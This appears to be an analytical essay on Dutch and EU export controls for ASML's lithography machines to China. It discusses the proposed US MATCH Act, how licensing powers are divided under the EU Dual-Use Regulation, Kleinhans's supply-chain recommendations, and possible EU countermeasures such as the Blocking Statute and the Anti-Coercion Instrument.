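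Their figures imply that China already has far more lithography capacity than this target requires. Suppose a wafer holds 80 large dies and only one in five works, the lowest yield they cite for SMIC's 5 nm process. Huawei would then need 100,000 wafers. With multi-patterning, a 7 nm wafer needs at most about 120 exposures, or 12 million in all. Five machines could do this at full speed, though in practice it would take perhaps ten. Most of China's machines make older chips, but chipmakers could reassign some of them. A ban on new sales would therefore do little to stop Huawei from reaching this target, though it could limit later growth. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's present output at only 1–2 per cent of the American-led industry's capacity, and name memory and packaging as further bottlenecks. Ending service could do more, since they say the machines need specialised maintenance about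 every six months.

The Dutch government could also refuse many of these sales under its current rules, because the older immersion machines have needed a Dutch licence since September 2024. For new machines, the dispute is now mostly about how strictly the government uses that power. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

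In Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), ASML's Dassen objects that the MATCH Act would restrict technology that is already 11 years old, while China imports considerable quantities of 3 and 4 nm chips. The machines' age is irrelevant, since SMIC makes 7 nm chips on them. The point about imports is better, but a government can stop chip exports later, whereas machines in a Chinese factory stay there. Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* reports that Fouquet defends servicing because without it ASML would no longer know where its machines are or what they do. This information helps security only if ASML passes it on and governments act on it.

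The evidence favours CNAS's view that older Dutch machines help China make AI chips. It also shows that the EUV ban has made production much more expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50 per cent more than that of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and that SMIC's yields are as low as 20 per cent. Kleinhans's limit of "10 or 7 nanometers" held for several years, but in December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor with a process slightly finer than 7 nm.

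His argument about leverage is strongest against a servicing ban. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would probably reduce Chinese output, but the Netherlands could not make the same threat again once Chinese engineers had learned to maintain the machines themselves. A ban might also leak, as earlier export controls did. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls grew broader over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. A servicing ban would be easier to enforce than most of CoCom's rules because one company employs the engineers.

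## Who decides in Europe, and what Kleinhans recommends

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, although trade policy in general belongs to the European Union. Export controls concern both trade and security, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU Dual-Use Regulation, divides responsibility for the controls between the EU and its member states. In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, his written answers to parliament in June, the trade minister called the regulation the leading legal framework for the Netherlands (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He also wrote that each country ultimately decides which controls it needs for its own security.

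### The common list and the national lists

Annex I of the regulation is a common list of dual-use items. Companies anywhere in the EU need a licence to export these items, though standing EU permits cover most exports to a few close partners such as the United States and Japan. The Commission updates the list, and an update becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the national governments sit, objects. Article 17 ties updates to commitments that member states have accepted in international arrangements. For years this meant waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a country that blocked an item there usually kept it off the European list too.

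Article 9 lets a member state prohibit exports of an unlisted item, or require a licence for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. The member state has to notify the Commission and the other member states but does not need their consent. The Dutch controls of 2023 are based on this article.

A national list covers only exports from the country that wrote it. In principle, a trader could buy a machine on the Dutch list, move it to another member state and export it from there. Article 10 lets other member states close this gap by applying the Dutch list themselves, once the Commission has published it. But an exporter needs a licence under this article only if the authorities have told it that the goods may be used in ways that threaten public security or human rights.

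The company applies for its licence in the member state where it has its seat. Officials there consider the end use, international obligations, and their own country's foreign and security policy. If another member state has recently refused an essentially identical export, they must consult that state first but can still grant the licence.

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Which items need a licence throughout the EU | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
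| Which further items need a licence | Each member state, for exports from its own territory |
| Whether to apply another member state's list | Each member state, exporter by exporter |
| Whether to grant a licence | The member state where the exporter has its seat |
| Customs checks and penalties | Each member state |

In 2023 this division left the Dutch government to negotiate with the United States alone. With Wassenaar blocked, the only legal basis left was a national one, so the Commission had no decision to make and nothing to bargain with. Other member states whose companies supplied ASML had no vote. The Dutch government also kept the talks confidential. Hess and Kleinhans (2023), in *Chip Diplomacy*, quote Mark Rutte, then prime minister, as telling the press that January, "we're not saying anything about it". But acting alone let the Netherlands choose its own thresholds without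 having to persuade 26 other governments.

### What moved to the EU level

Spain, France, Germany, Italy and other countries soon wrote their own lists. In a January 2024 White Paper on export controls, the Commission warned that a patchwork of national rules would weaken both the controls and the single market. It proposed common EU controls on items that some Wassenaar members were blocking, a forum for senior officials to discuss controls politically, and an earlier review of the regulation. In April 2025 the Commission recommended that governments consult one another on draft national lists, but the recommendation is not binding.

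The larger change came on 8 September 2025, when the Commission updated the common list without waiting for consensus at Wassenaar. It reasoned that the member states had committed to controlling the new items even though the group had not formally adopted them. The update, which took effect in November 2025, added quantum computers, certain advanced chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including deposition, etching and lithography machines.

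ASML still applies to the Dutch authorities for a licence, and they still decide, whether a machine is on the common EU list or only on the Dutch one. The update moved the licence requirement to the EU level for the items it added, but some press reports were wrong to say that Brussels had taken over enforcement. The update could not have done that, because Article 17 only lets the Commission change the lists of items. The rules on who grants licences are in the articles of the regulation, which only Parliament and the Council can amend.

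A common list makes it harder to press one government over which items to control, but the MATCH Act is largely about how officials handle licence applications. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill seeks controls on whole countries, with refusal as the default, including for servicing licences. He contrasted this with the European practice of judging each case. That practice is partly a policy choice, because Article 9 allows outright bans on unlisted items. The Dutch government could therefore partly meet the American demands under existing EU law, which gives Washington one reason to press it.

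### Mapping the supply chain

Kleinhans's advice to Europe concerns what officials need to know before they use such powers. He gave it in *Roundtable discussion “European Chips Act”*, his written statement to the Dutch parliament's economic affairs committee on 11 May 2022. The statement is about the proposed Chips Act, with its €43 billion for Europe's chip industry, and does not mention ASML or lithography. It mentions export controls only as one of several tools for which governments need better information.

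The proposal wanted governments to monitor the supply of chips, estimate demand and anticipate shortages. Kleinhans thought they should leave this to the industry, because they would depend on company data and always react more slowly than the companies. Many market analysts already followed the sector and had still failed to foresee the shortages that began in 2020. Even a government that saw a shortage coming could do little about it in the short term.

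He wanted governments to map the supply chain instead, recording who depends on whom, where the chokepoints are, which companies lead in a technology and how each market works. Officials need this information to decide on export restrictions, sanctions and investment screening, in which a government checks foreign purchases of domestic companies for security risks. Kleinhans objected that the responsible units in national ministries and the Commission often did this work in isolation and "from scratch". One office might study a Chinese bid for a German supplier while another, in a different capital, studied exports to the same buyer, and neither would benefit from the other's work.

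In his testimony a month later, he recommended that governments, including the American one, set up permanent units solely to map the chip supply chain, and perhaps later the supply chains of other technologies. He considered one-off reports and requests for information useful only as a start. The units would first combine trade, financial and market data that industry associations, analysts and the financial sector already hold, and ask companies only for what was missing. He did not want officials to fight companies over trade secrets.

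The history of the Dutch controls supports the idea of an EU unit. To judge a licence requirement for the NXT:1980i, officials had to know whether Chinese factories could use it for advanced chips, whether Nikon could replace it and how much of its content was American. These questions also matter in Tokyo, Berlin and Brussels. An EU unit could answer them once, and member states could set it up without giving up any licensing power.

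But two governments could agree on every entry in the map and still disagree about a licence, because most of the lost sales would fall on one Dutch company and its suppliers, while the security benefit would be spread across the alliance. Kleinhans did not say whether the EU should take over licensing, or how it should decide when its members' interests differ.

### Europe's strengths and its partners

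He also advised Europe to spread its money beyond a "cutting-edge mega-fab". European companies were strong in chips made from silicon carbide and gallium nitride, materials suited to electric cars and radio equipment. He wanted subsidies to build on that position, and gave the example of New York state, which in 2019 paid about half the cost of a $1 billion silicon carbide factory. He made the same point to the American commission, recommending that a country focus on "strengthening strengths" rather than copy what its allies already do well.

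Kleinhans also wanted subsidies for older generations of ordinary chips, because European industry would keep needing them. Designing a chip cost about $50 million for the 28 nm generation and $174 million for 10 nm, too much for a product that sells in small numbers. By one estimate he cited, up to half of the chip content of a car would still come from older processes in 2030. China was investing more than any other region in factories for these older processes, so Europe's dependence on China would grow. Controls on advanced lithography machines don't reduce this dependence, and could increase it if they lead Chinese chipmakers to invest more of their money in older generations.

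Kleinhans argued that new factories would make Europe more competitive but would not protect it from shortages. Europe had less than 7 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity. Even if it doubled its share within the decade, its industries would still buy mainly from Asia. He recommended securing supply through closer partnerships, especially with Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

The Chips Act proposal also contained crisis powers, including bans on exporting chips during a shortage, joint purchasing, and priority orders that factories would have to fill first. Kleinhans said these might work for vaccines but not for chips. Even with a priority order, a chip would take four to six months to leave the factory, plus the time needed to reschedule production. He did not explain separately why an export ban would fail, but one reason follows from his other work. European factories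 send most of their finished wafers to Asia for packaging, so a ban that covered those wafers would prevent Europe's own chips from being completed. He preferred that chip buyers hold larger stocks, use several suppliers and place long-term orders.

This objection is about chips that Europe might want to keep for itself, not about whether Europe should withhold chipmaking machines from China. His testimony is the better source on that second question.

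### What the partnerships say about export controls

Kleinhans and Lee (2022) wrote in *China Semiconductor Observatory* that much depended on how companies and governments outside the United States responded to the American controls of October 2022. They said they would assess the effects in a further report in late 2023. Kleinhans's interface profile lists no such report and no paper on the Dutch rules. The closest is *Chip Diplomacy*, published on 26 October 2023, eight weeks after those rules took effect.

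For that paper, Hess and Kleinhans read more than 150 public documents from partnerships between governments. By then, the EU had made agreements covering chips with Japan, South Korea and Singapore, three of the four partners Kleinhans had named in 2022. The paper lists 15 bilateral and trilateral partnerships, none of them between the EU and Taiwan.

The agreements also differ on export controls. South Korea and the United States set up a working group, while South Korea and the EU agreed only to "exchange views". Hess and Kleinhans attribute South Korea's interest to the damage that American controls did to Samsung and SK Hynix. The division of powers in Europe probably also explains the difference, since the Commission cannot promise a partner how the Netherlands will decide on a licence. The Commission's talks with the United States moved towards coordinating export controls during 2022,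 but the agreement that mattered for ASML came from separate talks among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

The paper's three main conclusions deal with the lack of cooperation on training workers, the Commission's focus on research and crisis preparation, and the American wish to move production out of China. None of them concerns a common EU export policy. The paper also warns that a partnership depends on officials having time to carry it out and on companies that may not share their governments' view of the risks.

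### Coalitions and bargaining chips

The Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague, has proposed that the few countries that make a product form a coalition and agree on export controls without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. This fits Kleinhans's call to coordinate with allies, and it would remove Russia's veto. For immersion lithography, the coalition could consist of just the Netherlands and Japan, the only countries with manufacturers. The two governments signed a memorandum on semiconductors in June 2023.

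A coalition that includes the United States, however, would not by itself protect its smaller members. The January 2023 understanding created such a coalition, but nine months later Washington extended its own rules to older ASML machines. Clingendael's proposal is more detailed than Kleinhans's recommendations about who should agree on controls. But Kleinhans's emphasis on stating the purpose of a measure is still relevant, because states that agree on what to control may have different reasons for doing so. Sjoerdsma calls the Dutch approach "surgical" and limits it to national security risks, while some supporters of the American controls also want to hold back China's AI industry as a whole.

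A more confrontational proposal is for Europe to threaten to withhold ASML's machines or servicing unless the Chinese or US government gives way. Kleinhans agreed that Western governments should keep critical positions in the supply chain because they provide leverage, but he was writing about leverage that the United States and its allies would hold together in dealing with China. A threat against the United States would target the alliance he wanted to preserve.

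ASML's monopoly gives Europe some influence, because the United States cannot replace the company's machines and American chipmakers would suffer if they lost access to them. But critics argue that it gives Europe no strategic control, and much of the evidence supports them. ASML sells most of its machines outside Europe and needs a licence from the Dutch government, which other European countries cannot instruct. It also depends on the American parts that brought some of its machines under American law in 2023. Kleinhans's finding that no region controls every step of advanced chipmaking leads to a similar conclusion.

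### The European response to the MATCH Act

On 26 November 2026, Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the US bill from passing. If it became law, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports these plans, citing Reuters. Sjoerdsma also objected that the United States still let some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding stricter controls from its allies.

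EU trade ministers met four days later. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's key suppliers, are German. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

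Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. ASML denies an American accusation that an advanced machine reached China. But the bill's supporters complain mainly about machines that ASML sold legally and still services, and that complaint does not depend on anyone having evaded the rules.

Europe has another reason to oppose a sudden cut-off. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that a cut-off would reduce output at the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC when memory is already scarce. Memory prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, while the Commission was planning to triple Europe's data centre capacity within seven years. In Kleinhans's terms, a measure meant to serve national security would weaken the resilience of supply.

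Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026) reported that the ministers discussed what to do if Congress passes the bill, but that Sjoerdsma declined to name any measures. He said only that a joint European response was very important. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) described the Commission as already preparing for a new trade confrontation. In June Sjoerdsma had told parliament that EU law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but again named none. Two existing laws fit that description.

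The Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to its annex. ASML would then have to break European law or risk losing access to American parts, unless the Commission allowed it to comply with the act. China has a comparable decree and, Sjoerdsma told parliament, plans to list foreign companies and people that help carry out extraterritorial laws. China could therefore penalise ASML for complying with American law.

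The Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 targets governments instead of companies. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy, which is close to what the MATCH Act would do. Countermeasures can include tariffs and export restrictions, so this is also the law that would let the EU use ASML as a bargaining chip. However, the procedure can take about six months, because the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case and the Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether there is coercion. That is longer than the 150 days the bill would give allies to comply, although the Commission could begin while the bill is still only a threat.

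The Council's decision also requires a qualified majority of 15 member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it on 30 November account for six states and about 45 per cent of the population. Other governments may well join them, but countermeasures are riskier than opposing a bill, because the United States could retaliate against industries unrelated to chips. To choose a measure that hurts the United States more than Europe, officials would need to know which American companies depend on which European suppliers, and how quickly they could replace them. Kleinhans had wanted governments to map these dependencies in 2022.
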